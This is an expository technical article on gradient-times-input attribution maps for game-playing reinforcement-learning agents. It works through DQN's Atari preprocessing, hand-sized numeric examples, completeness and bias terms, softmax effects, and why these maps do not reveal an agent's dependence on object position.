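# Gradient-times-input attribution for game-playing policies: what is on the screen and where it is

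## What a game-playing policy sees, and what it means to attribute its choice to pixels

Gradient-times-input is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It gives each input number a score, meant as that number's share of the output. The score is the number multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to it. When the network plays a video game from the screen, the input numbers are pixel values, so a person can lay the scores over the game frame to see which parts of the screen counted towards a move.

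Game-playing networks are trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries out actions in an environment and learns from a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, a function that takes an array of numbers, the observation, and returns an action or, more often, a probability for each action. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates future reward from the present situation. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, uses "observation" to mean partial information about the state of the environment. A game screen fits this description because it does not show everything the game keeps track of. The survey sorts explanations by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of play or, as gradient-times-input does, one action in one situation.

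### From the console to the network

Much of the research on explaining game-playing agents uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set the pattern for feeding the console's screen to a network with its deep Q-network, or DQN. The console draws 60 pictures a second, each 210 by 160 pixels in a palette of 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues converted each picture to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cut out an 84-by-84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They used a square because their convolution software accepted only square inputs. Each pixel is then one number, its brightness.

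A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. Mnih and colleagues therefore stacked the last four processed frames into one input, from which a network can infer approximate velocity, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The agent also skipped frames, using only one in every three or four depending on the game, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). At one in four, the stack spans about a fifth of a second of play.

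The table shows how the 2013 network processes a picture. The grid sizes in the convolutional rows follow from the filter sizes and step lengths, assuming the network adds no padding at the edges.

| Stage | Shape | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Console picture | 210 × 160, 128 colours | 33,600 pixels |
| Greyscale, reduced | 110 × 84 | 9,240 |
| Cropped | 84 × 84 | 7,056 |
| Stack of four frames (the observation) | 84 × 84 × 4 | 28,224 |
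| First convolutional layer | 20 × 20 × 16 | 6,400 |
| Second convolutional layer | 9 × 9 × 32 | 2,592 |
| Dense layer | 256 | 256 |
| Output | one per action | 4 to 18 |

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and records how strongly the patch at each position matches each filter. The first layer here has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, and the second has 32 filters of 4 by 4 that move two cells at a time. After each layer, a rectifier replaces negative results with zero. Each unit in the dense layer takes a weighted sum of all 2,592 outputs of the second layer. A larger version from 2015, which *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) reuses almost unchanged, has three convolutional layers and 512 dense units but takes the same 84-by-84-by-4 input.

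*Learning to Play* calls convolutional networks shift-invariant feature recognisers, but this network's output still depends on where a feature appears. A filter that responds to a ball does so wherever the ball is, because it applies the same weights at every position. The response appears in the grid cell that corresponds to the ball's location, and the dense layer has a separate weight for every cell, so a ball on the left affects the output through different weights than a ball on the right. Without position information, the network could not play any game in which a paddle has to meet a ball.

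DQN's outputs are estimates of the future reward for each action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest one. So DQN is strictly a value function with a policy read off it. Other agents compute a policy directly. Their networks end in logits, raw scores with one for each action, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum. The agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) do both jobs with one network: for a game with *n* actions the last layer has *n* + 1 units, of which *n* feed the softmax and the remaining one estimates the value. (Those agents take one frame at a time and carry the past in a recurrent layer, a kind of memory, so a frame stack is common but not universal.)

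### Slopes and shares

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the logit for "move left" is 2.000. If we raise the pixel to 0.61, keep every other input the same, and run the network again, the logit might rise to 2.003. That is an increase of 0.003 for a change of 0.01, a slope of 0.3. The partial derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel is the limit of this slope as the change shrinks to zero. If the derivative is negative, brightening the pixel lowers the logit. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all 28,224 inputs. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the whole list in a single backward pass, without changing the pixels one by one.

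A sensitivity map is a picture of the gradient alone. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew such maps for image classifiers and credited earlier work on Bayesian classification with a similar technique. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, reported that multiplying the gradient by the input improved the maps substantially, though they wrote the paper to argue for a different method, DeepLIFT.

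Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the number measures. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments. Suppose that capital in ten years' time equals 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first supplies 105,000 dollars of the final 115,000 and the second only 10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000.) The second investment has the larger slope, but the first contributes more to the total. The slope measures how much another dollar would add, and multiplying it by the amount invested gives how much that investment contributed.

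An attribution gives each input a signed score, meant to be that input's contribution to a chosen output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses a car detector to distinguish attribution from sensitivity. Sensitivity concerns what would make an image more or less a car, and attribution concerns what makes it a car. In a game frame, the slope at one of the ball's pixels measures how the logit would change if that pixel were slightly brighter, while the attribution is supposed to be the part of the current logit that the pixel accounts for. It is easy to check whether multiplying value by slope gives that part in the investment example, where everything is linear, but much harder in a deep network.

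*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) stresses that every additive attribution measures shares relative to a reference input, whether or not its user states one. For gradient-times-input, the reference is an input of all zeros, which for ordinary brightness values is a black screen. Different choices of this kind produce different maps. The paper cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also warns against reading gradient-based scores as causal effects, meaning predictions of what would happen if someone changed the feature. That warning matters a good deal for games, where making such a change is possible and often easy.

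The choice of output also matters. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a pixel that raises every logit by the same amount can have a high score for "move left" without making that move more likely. Shrikumar and colleagues noticed this problem in classifiers and proposed subtracting the average weight across classes. The probability of one class can also rise merely because the scores of the others fall, so Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores to probabilities when they generated images to fit a class. The difference between the left and right logits is the more natural target for explaining why an agent went left and not right. A map of the value output instead shows which pixels raised or lowered the network's estimate of future reward.

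### What is drawn, and where

In a game with a paddle and a ball, content is what the screen shows, such as the ball's presence, brightness and shape. Position is where the screen shows it, such as the ball's column and row. Either can change without the other, as when the ball turns from white to grey in place or slides ten columns to the right.

Recolouring the ball and moving it change the network's input in quite different ways. Suppose one row of the screen is five pixels wide, with a one-pixel white ball in the middle: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Recolouring the ball gives 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, which changes one entry, the ball's brightness. Moving it one step to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, which changes two entries. The ball's column is represented only by which entry is lit, and no entry stores it as a number. Motion is represented similarly, by the ball lighting different entries in successive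 frames of a frame stack.

Preprocessing limits what can count as content. Greyscale conversion gives a red ball and a green ball of equal brightness the same pixel values, so changing one to the other doesn't alter the input to a network like DQN, and no attribution method could find a response to the change.

Position can enter a policy in three ways. In DQN, it is implicit in which pixels are lit. Mnih and colleagues gave their network neither hand-designed visual features nor the emulator's internal state, so it can compute the ball's column only from those pixels.

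A designer can also supply position explicitly. The input may be a list of objects with their coordinates, or include a coordinate channel, an extra image layer whose value at each pixel is that pixel's column or row. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) mentions two sets of Atari environments, OCAtari and JAXAtari, that provide structured, object-centred states. If a policy receives the ball's column as a number, that number has a slope and an attribution like any other input.

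Finally, position is a variable inside the game, and the console turns it into pixels. Maier and colleagues describe how the Atari 2600 does this. The console has 128 bytes of working memory and a video chip with registers, small storage cells, for the colour, shape and position of its moving figures, or sprites. It stores no copy of the picture, so the processor has to write to the video chip in step with the beam that draws each line of the television image. The timing of a write sets the column where a sprite appears. A policy that plays from pixels receives none of this information, but someone with access to the emulator can still study how the pixels depend on the position variable, and then how the policy depends on the pixels. Maier and colleagues studied only how the pixels depend on the machine, not a learned agent.

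### The auditor's problem

Suppose an agent in a platform game picks up the coin at the end of every level, and in every training level the coin sits against the right-hand wall. The agent may be reacting to the coin itself (content) or to the place where coins usually are (position). Both explanations fit its perfect record, and more play on the same levels can't distinguish them. Moving the coin can, because an agent that reacts to the coin will change course, while one that reacts to position will still run to the wall. This question arose for a real trained agent in the platform game CoinRun.

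Image classifiers have a related problem, because their high measured accuracy can come from artefacts in the data. Montavon and colleagues therefore treat explanation as part of validation. They describe work by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who compared the total attribution inside the box around an object with the total for the rest of the image to measure how far a classifier relied on the object and how far on its surroundings. The same comparison on a game frame would show whether the coin's pixels contributed to the agent's choice. It would not show whether the network responds to coins or to anything bright near the right-hand wall, because the coin's pixels lie inside the box in both cases. To distinguish the two, an auditor has to change the game by putting another bright object where the coin was and moving the coin somewhere new.

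## How gradient-times-input is computed, and when its scores add up

The pixel in the earlier example had a brightness of 0.60, and the logit for "move left" rose by 0.3 per unit of brightness. Its gradient-times-input score is the product of the two, 0.18. For any input array x and any single output f, the score of input number i is

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on attribution for image-recognition networks, writes the same definition for the whole array at once as x ⊙ ∇f(x), where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A program computes the map in five steps:

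1. It runs the network forward on the observation and stores the intermediate results.
2. It picks one number to explain, for example the logit of the action the agent took.
3. It runs backpropagation from that number to the input without changing the weights, which gives an array of slopes with the same shape as the observation.
4. It multiplies each slope by the matching input value.
5. It pools the scores that belong to the same place on the screen, so that the result fits over the frame.

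Each screen location has four scores in a stack of four frames and three in a colour frame, and the pooling step combines them into one. Shrikumar and colleagues added the three colour scores with their signs. For maps of the gradient alone, researchers usually add the absolute values, according to *When Explanations Lie* (2019).

The choice between signed and absolute sums across frames can determine whether a pixel appears on the map at all. Suppose a policy detects motion by subtracting the previous frame from the current one, so the logit's slope is +1 for a pixel in the current frame and −1 for the same pixel in the previous frame. A pixel that is white in both frames then scores +1 and −1. The signed sum is 0, so the pixel disappears from the map, while the absolute sum is 2, so it is among the brightest. Both maps are defensible, because the pixel has no net effect on the logit but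 the network does use it. Only the signed sum preserves the map's total, so only signed maps can support a claim that the scores add up to the output. An auditor can also avoid the choice by showing the four frames separately.

### An example small enough to work by hand

Take a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output. ReLU is the rectifier from the previous section.

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

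h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 0.5)

f = 3h₁ + h₂

The constants +1 and −0.5 are biases, which the network adds whatever the input is. At x = (0.5, 1, 0), the first hidden unit is ReLU(1 − 1 + 1) = 1 and the second is ReLU(1 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.5. The output is 3 · 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

Both rectifiers received positive numbers, so both have a slope of 1 and backpropagation passes the gradient through them unchanged. The first input affects the output only through h₁, with slope 3 · 2 = 6. The second affects it through both units, with slope 3 · (−1) + 1 = −2. The third has slope 1. Multiplying each slope by its input value gives the scores. The last column shows how much the output actually falls when we set only that input to zero and rerun the network.

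| Input | Value | Slope | Score | Fall in output when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2.5 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns nearly agree, and there is a reason for that. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order Taylor approximation, meaning a straight-line estimate, of the change in the output if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact as long as no rectifier switches on or off along the way. Setting x₂ to zero switches off h₂, and the straight line misses the switch. (The third input scores zero only because its value is zero, although the output does respond to it.)

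The three scores sum to 1, but the output is 3.5. The biases account for the missing 2.5. The output has slope 3 with respect to the first bias, which contributes 3 · 1 = 3, and slope 1 with respect to the second, which contributes 1 · (−0.5) = −0.5. The scores also don't sum to the change in output from a zero input. With all inputs at zero, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 3, so the change is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5.

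### When the scores are complete

Scores are complete when they add up to the output, or to its difference from the output at a baseline. In a linear network, f = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the slope for each input xᵢ is its weight wᵢ, so the scores are wᵢxᵢ and sum to f − b. Since b is the output at zero input, the scores are complete relative to a zero baseline, and if b is zero they also add up to the output.

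ReLU networks without biases are complete too, although they aren't linear. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, base the proof on how such a network scales. If we double every input, every weighted sum in the first layer doubles. A rectifier turns a doubled positive number into a doubled output and leaves a negative one at zero, so the layer's outputs double, and the same happens at each later layer. In general, for any k greater than zero,

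f(kx) = k · f(x)

Differentiate both sides with respect to k. The left side gives x · ∇f(kx), the sum of each input times its slope at kx, and the right side gives f(x). Setting k = 1 leaves

x₁ · ∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₙ · ∂f/∂xₙ = f(x)

which is the statement that the scores add up to the output. In the small example, removing both biases and taking x = (1, 1, 0) gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1 and an output of 4. The slopes are still 6, −2 and 1, and the scores 6, −2 and 0 sum to 4.

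The scaling rule also relates gradient-times-input to integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the input before multiplying. Differentiating f(kx) = k · f(x) with respect to x, instead of k, gives ∇f(kx) = ∇f(x). The slopes are therefore the same everywhere on the line from a black screen to the actual frame, except at the black screen itself. Averaging them gives the slope at the frame, so in a bias-free ReLU network gradient-times-input equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline. With biases, the two methods can give different scores. At the original input of (0.5, 1, 0), with the biases restored, h₂ is off for the first half of the path, and integrated gradients gives 3, −2.5 and 0, which sum to the true difference of 0.5.

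Most trained networks do have biases. For a ReLU network with biases b, Srinivas and Fleuret prove that

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The second sum is the remainder, 2.5 in the example. Unlike the constant in a linear model, it changes from frame to frame, because each bias contributes only while there is an active path from its unit to the output. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using running averages, also adds offsets that act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit biases. Curved activation functions leave a remainder too. A tanh unit with an input of 2 outputs 0.964, but its slope there is only 0.071, so slope times input accounts for 0.141 and the other 0.823 acts like a bias.

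Because the scores leave out the biases, a policy's map can miss the main reason for an action. If two actions have equal logits, adding 5 to the output bias of "move left" raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.993 on that frame. The gradient of the "move left" logit doesn't change, so the map stays the same. An agent that goes left because of what is on the screen can therefore have the same logit map as one that goes left almost regardless. An auditor can check for this quickly by comparing the sum of the scores with the logit, and should report the gap along with the map.

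Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map with one number per input can in general be both complete and constant within each region where the network is linear. The second property matters because the output's sensitivity is constant within such a region. The two conflict because a linear function of n inputs has n weights plus a bias, and n numbers can't encode n + 1. The plain gradient has only the second property. In a network with biases, gradient-times-input has neither, because its scores vary with pixel brightness within a region and omit the bias.

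### Relevance propagation and FullGrad

Layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method, often computes the same thing as gradient-times-input, although its procedure looks quite different. It starts with the output value and passes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each one contributed to its weighted sum.

In the example, the output of 3.5 splits into 3 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂. The sum inside h₁ was 1, with 1 from the first input, −1 from the second and 1 from the bias, so the 3 splits into 3, −3 and 3. The sum inside h₂ was 0.5, with 1 from the second input, 0 from the third and −0.5 from the bias, so the 0.5 splits into 1, 0 and −0.5. Adding up each input's shares gives the gradient-times-input scores, which are 3, −2 and 0. The other 2.5 of the output comes from the biases.

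Shrikumar and colleagues proved why relevance propagation gives the input times the gradient. Each unit's activation appears once as a divisor, when relevance passes from the unit to the layer below, and once as a factor, when the unit receives relevance from the layer above. The two cancel, leaving the input times the product of the weights along each active path, which is the input times the gradient. The proof requires piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, and a divisor that includes the bias.

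Ancona and colleagues proved that the basic propagation rule is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with each activation function's slope replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. They can differ for other activations. For the tanh unit above, the ratio is 0.482 and the slope is 0.071, so relevance propagation passes back almost seven times as much as ordinary backpropagation. This difference matters for agents with a memory, because recurrent layers commonly use tanh and similar curves in their gates.

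FullGrad, which Srinivas and Fleuret proposed in 2019, keeps the bias terms and displays them as maps. A convolutional filter adds the same bias at every position, so multiplying that bias by the gradient at each position gives a grid of scores. In the 2013 DQN from the previous section, each of the 16 first-layer filters would give a 20-by-20 grid and each of the 32 second-layer filters a 9-by-9 grid. FullGrad takes the absolute values of the input scores and of each bias grid, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the grids to the size of the image and adds everything together.

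FullGrad's equation is exact, but the scores in its map don't add up to the output, because taking absolute values and rescaling break the sum. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the practical version also drops the biases of fully connected layers. In DQN, these include the dense layer's 256 biases, which have no location on the screen, and the output biases, so FullGrad would not reveal the agent that goes left regardless of what is on the screen. An exact account has to list these bias terms as numbers beside the map. Training the network without biases avoids the problem, because the input scores alone then add up to the output, as *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) notes for image classifiers.

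### Scoring hidden units instead of pixels

The formula works at any layer. If a hidden unit has activation aₖ, its score is aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ, often called gradient times activation. In the example, h₁ scores 1 · 3 = 3 and h₂ scores 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. These do sum to 3.5, because the activations already include the biases. Scores at a hidden layer leave out only the biases of later layers.

For a convolutional layer, the program adds the scores of all channels at each grid position and overlays the resulting coarse grid on the frame. Each cell in DQN's second layer depends on a 20-by-20-pixel patch of the input, and neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart, so a high score locates its cause only to within a 20-by-20 patch. But the score reflects a detected pattern rather than a single pixel's brightness, so a dark object that excites a filter can get a nonzero score at this layer even though its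 zero-valued pixels score zero at the input.

### Logit, probability, log-probability or value

Everything so far takes the output f as given, but a policy network offers several candidates. Write z(a) for the logit of action a and π(a) for its probability. Softmax defines the logarithm of the probability as

log π(a) = z(a) − log Σ_b exp z(b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. Differentiating the last term gives each exp z(b) divided by the total, which is π(b), times the slope of z(b). So, for any pixel,

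∂ log π(a) = ∂z(a) − Σ_b π(b) · ∂z(b)

The slope of an action's log-probability is the slope of its logit minus the average slope of all the actions' logits, weighted by each action's probability. Shrikumar and colleagues' correction for classifiers, mentioned earlier, subtracts an unweighted average, which is the same when all actions are equally likely. The slope of the probability itself is π(a) times the slope of the log-probability.

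Because the probabilities sum to 1, the formula can also take the form

∂ log π(a) = Σ_b π(b) · (∂z(a) − ∂z(b))

The term for b = a is zero. The other terms have weights that sum to 1 − π(a), so the whole expression shrinks towards zero as π(a) approaches 1.

Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and brightening one pixel raises the left logit with a slope of 0.3 and lowers the right logit with a slope of −0.1. In the table, these slopes stay fixed and only the policy's probability of going left changes.

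| Probability of left | Slope of left logit | Slope of left minus right | Slope of log-probability | Slope of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.00396 |
| 0.999 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.0003996 |

Between the first row and the last, the log-probability slope falls by a factor of 500, although the pixel has the same effect on the logits. The probability barely changes because it is already close to 1. The slope of the rejected action's log-probability doesn't shrink this way. When the chosen action's probability is 0.99, that slope is −0.1 − (0.99 · 0.3 − 0.01 · 0.1) = −0.396.

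If a whole episode is plotted on one brightness scale, the map looks faded in the frames where the agent is surest, as if nothing on the screen mattered. Rescaling each frame to its own maximum hides the fading, but on near-certain frames it amplifies very small scores, which may be mostly noise. With more than two actions, the map also gives more weight to whatever separates the chosen action from the next most likely one.

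Softmax also breaks completeness. In a bias-free ReLU network with logits of 2 and 0, the probability of the first action is 0.881. The gradient-times-input scores for its log-probability sum to 2 − 0.881 · 2 = 0.238. The log-probability is −0.127, which is 0.566 higher than at a black screen, so the sum matches neither the log-probability nor the difference.

The value output has no softmax, so its gradient does not fade through softmax saturation, and its scores add up under the same conditions as a logit's. However, a pixel can strongly affect the value without affecting the choice of action, for instance when it shows a bonus that the agent will collect whatever it does. DQN's outputs include both kinds of influence. The part shared by all actions reflects the situation, and only the differences between actions affect the choice.

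### The same function added to every logit

Logits avoid the fading, but the earlier problem of a pixel that raises every logit equally is a special case of a more basic defect. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add the same function g(x) of the input to every logit z(a) of a network. The addition cancels in softmax, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. However, the slopes of each logit change by the slopes of g, which can be any function.

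Let g be twice the brightness of one pixel in the scoreboard. On a frame where that pixel is white, adding g raises every logit by 2, and the pixel gains a score of 2 in every action's map, but the agent plays exactly as before. Someone reading the "move left" map would wrongly conclude that the agent uses the scoreboard when it goes left. The map of the log-probability does not change, because the weighted average in its formula also contains the slope of g and cancels it. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) discusses inputs of this kind, for which the logit's slope can be any size while the probability's slope is zero.

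This can matter even when nobody has tampered with the network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) points out that altering a classifier in this way leaves it at the same minimum of its training loss, because the loss depends only on the final probabilities. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose training objective depends on its logits only through the action probabilities. Such training does not directly push the shared part of the logits to be small or meaningful. DQN is an exception because its outputs have to match future rewards, and an arbitrary addition would make them wrong.

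Logit maps of ordinary classifiers often highlight the right object, even though logit slopes can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also encode, as a by-product, a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the slopes reflect this model. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Two versions had training terms that improved the implicit image model, and another had a term that made it worse. They then replaced the pixels that each network's map ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy remained. The two networks with improved image models retained the most accuracy, and the one with the worsened model retained the least.

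They also used all the maps to pick pixels for the same ordinary network. Maps from the two improved networks identified its irrelevant pixels better than its own map did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a map's quality comes from describing its own network's decision. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible. These experiments cover only photographs and the gradient alone, but the algebra of the shift also holds for any softmax policy and for gradient-times-input.

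Log-probabilities are safer than logits, but they have a similar problem. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, fast ripple to the loss can change its slopes a great deal. For one action, the loss is minus the log-probability. A ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 1,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slopes by up to 1. The ripple does change the policy slightly, whereas the logit shift doesn't change behaviour at all.

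The difference between two logits is the natural target for questions about a choice, and it has two other advantages. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the common function g cancels, and it does not fade, as the table shows. In a bias-free ReLU network, its scores add up to the margin between the two actions. The auditor has to name the alternative, however, and "why left and not right" can have a different answer from "why left and not jump".

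### What recent papers compute

Three papers from 2026 use gradient maps on policies or value functions that take images as input. All three use the gradient without multiplying it by the input, so their maps show where the output is sensitive and are not meant to divide that output into shares.

In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) compared two networks on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The standard Procgen input is a single 64 by 64 pixel colour frame, but they rendered the games at sizes from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112. Impala feeds every cell of its last convolutional grid to the next layer through separate weights, as DQN does. Impoola first averages each channel over the whole grid. With each network at its best setting, Impoola scored 28% higher than Impala on unseen levels.

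To find out why, they computed the gradients of the value and of log π(a) on one game, Starpilot, in which the agent has to track small, fast projectiles and enemies. (They call log π(a) a policy logit, but their formula gives the log-probability, so the fading can affect it and the shift cannot.) They took absolute values, clipped them at the 99th percentile, rescaled each frame from 0 to 1 and measured the fraction of pixels below 0.1. For Impoola's policy, that fraction rose from about 0.72 at 64 by 64 to 0.82 at 112 by 112. For Impala's policy, it stayed roughly constant on unseen levels. The value maps of both networks stayed broad.

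Trumpp and colleagues interpret the rise as more localised attention to the agent's ship, enemies and projectiles, and their sample masks fit this interpretation. The count alone is weaker evidence because the cut-off is relative to the steepest gradients in the frame, so the count rises if the background becomes less influential or if a few objects become more influential. Rescaling each frame also hides any overall drop in gradient size, and taking absolute values hides whether a projectile counted for or against the move.

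Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use the gradient during training. They differentiate an action-value estimate with respect to the image and mask all but the pixels with the largest gradients. The image encoder must then encode the masked image well enough to predict the next observation and the action that led to it. For this purpose, the gradient map has to keep enough of the pixels that help with prediction, but it doesn't have to be a faithful explanation.

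Robot policies output continuous movements, so they have no logits to choose from. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust the late layers of a model while it turns camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of arm movements. To test whether the adjusted model relies more on the object it is supposed to handle, they average the movements into one vector u and project u onto its own direction, which they hold fixed during backpropagation. This gives a single number, roughly the length of u. They take the magnitude of its gradient at each pixel, pooled over the colour channels, and report what fraction of the total falls on the target object. The fraction was higher with the adjustment in all five groups of test tasks.

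The map scores pixels only for making the average movement larger or smaller, so it leaves out any effect on direction. For example, if an arm is moving straight ahead, u = (0, 1), and a pixel would push it sideways, changing u by (0.5, 0) per unit of brightness, the projection of that change onto (0, 1) is zero. The pixel therefore gets no score, even though it may determine whether the arm goes to the left or the right of a cup. A pixel that speeds up the first half of the sequence and slows the second half by the same amount also gets no score, because the two effects cancel in the average.

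Besides using the gradient, Zhao and colleagues painted over the target object with the image's mean colour and measured how much the activations in a late layer changed. The relative change was 0.056 in the original model and 0.087 with STAR. In both cases, painting over a similar area elsewhere changed the activations less.

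## Why recolouring an object and moving it are different questions

Both factors in a gradient-times-input score, the pixel's value and the slope, concern brightness. Moving an object darkens some pixels while brightening others, so every score on a map can be correct without showing what would happen if the object moved. This argument follows from the definitions in the previous sections, not from experiments. The papers cited here are mostly sources for the standard mathematics of shifting an image.

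### Four policies and one white pixel

For example, a screen might have one row and five columns, all black except for a sprite of brightness 1 in column 3. The policy is linear and has no bias, and its output is the logit for "right" minus the logit for "left". Because only one pixel is lit, the output is the weight for the sprite's column.

| Policy | Weights | Map | Output now | Output with the sprite in column 4 | Change |
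|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Flat | (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Falling | (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Centred | (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The rising, flat and falling policies have the same map, although the rising and falling policies respond to the move in opposite ways and the flat policy does not respond. The centred policy goes left when the sprite is left of the middle and right when the sprite is right of it. Its map is blank on this frame, even though its choice depends entirely on the sprite's position.

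Conversely, two policies can play identically but have different maps. The rising weights are the centred weights plus 2 in every column, so on a screen with one white sprite they add 2 to the output wherever the sprite is. If we give the rising policy an output bias of −2, its output matches the centred policy's at every sprite position. But when the sprite is in column 3, the rising policy's map gives it a score of 2, and the centred policy's gives it 0. Both maps are correct, because the policies respond differently to brightness. If the sprite dims to 0.5 in that column, the rising policy's output falls from 0 to −1, while the centred policy's stays at 0. This difference never appears in a game with only white sprites.

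An auditor who watches the map over many frames can see the dependence on position, because the sprite's score under the centred policy runs from −2 to 2 as the sprite crosses the screen. But in this example the score equals the output, so plotting the output against the sprite's column would reveal the same thing without a map. In a real game other objects also move, and in a nonlinear network they can change the slopes at the sprite's pixels, so a change in the sprite's score may not come from its own movement.

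### What the product measures

The output for a sprite of brightness s in column c is

f(s, c) = s · w(c)

where w(c) is the weight of column c. The content derivative holds the column fixed and changes the brightness. It equals w(c), and multiplying it by s gives the score on the map. The position derivative holds the brightness fixed and changes the column. If we draw the weights as a smooth curve, it equals s times the slope of that curve. So for a white sprite the map shows the height of the curve at the sprite's column, while the effect of a small move depends on its slope there. A curve can pass through the same height going up, going down or level, as the rising, falling and flat policies do.

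The same reading holds for any differentiable network and for objects of any size. Multiply the brightness of all the object's pixels by a factor k and leave the rest of the frame alone. By the chain rule, the rate of change of the output at k = 1 is

Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, summed over the object's pixels

which is the object's total gradient-times-input score. If a ball's scores add up to 3, making the ball 1% brighter in place raises the output by about 0.03.

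On a colour frame, gradient times input doesn't even cover every change of colour. Suppose a pure red sprite has brightness 1 in the red channel and 0 in the green, and a linear policy's slopes are 0.5 for red and −0.5 for green. The scores are then 0.5 and 0. Fading the sprite to black lowers the output by 0.5, the sum of the scores. Turning it green lowers the output by 1, because raising the green channel, which scored zero, lowers it by another 0.5.

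### What the gradient keeps and the product deletes

The gradient of a linear policy is its list of weights, so the raw gradient distinguishes all four policies in the table. It also gives the effect of the move, w₄ − w₃, which is the slope at the new column minus the slope at the old one. Multiplying the gradient by brightness sets four of the five numbers, including w₄, to zero because those pixels are black.

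According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), researchers introduced gradient-times-input to make attribution maps sharper. On a game screen with a black background, some of that sharpness comes from removing the gradients around each object, which are the ones relevant to where it could move next.

A wider sprite doesn't remove the ambiguity as long as its edges are sharp. If a solid white sprite fills columns 2 to 4 on a black background, moving it one column right only darkens column 2 and lights column 5, so the output changes by w₅ − w₂. With weights (0, 2, 2, 2, v), the attribution map is (0, 2, 2, 2, 0) whatever v is, but the output changes by v − 2, which can be any number. On a grey background, column 5 would have a nonzero score, but a viewer would read it as credit for the background.

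At a black pixel, the raw gradient measures the effect of brightening that pixel slightly while the sprite stays where it is. In a linear policy, these gradients are enough to calculate the exact effect of moving the sprite anywhere, but they may not be enough in a deep network.

### The derivative with respect to position

A sprite that can only occupy whole columns has no derivative with respect to position, because its column changes in jumps. Maier and colleagues ran into this problem in their differentiable Atari console, where the gradient through the sprite's column is zero until a smooth substitute replaces the jump. To define a derivative, we need a picture that changes gradually as the object moves.

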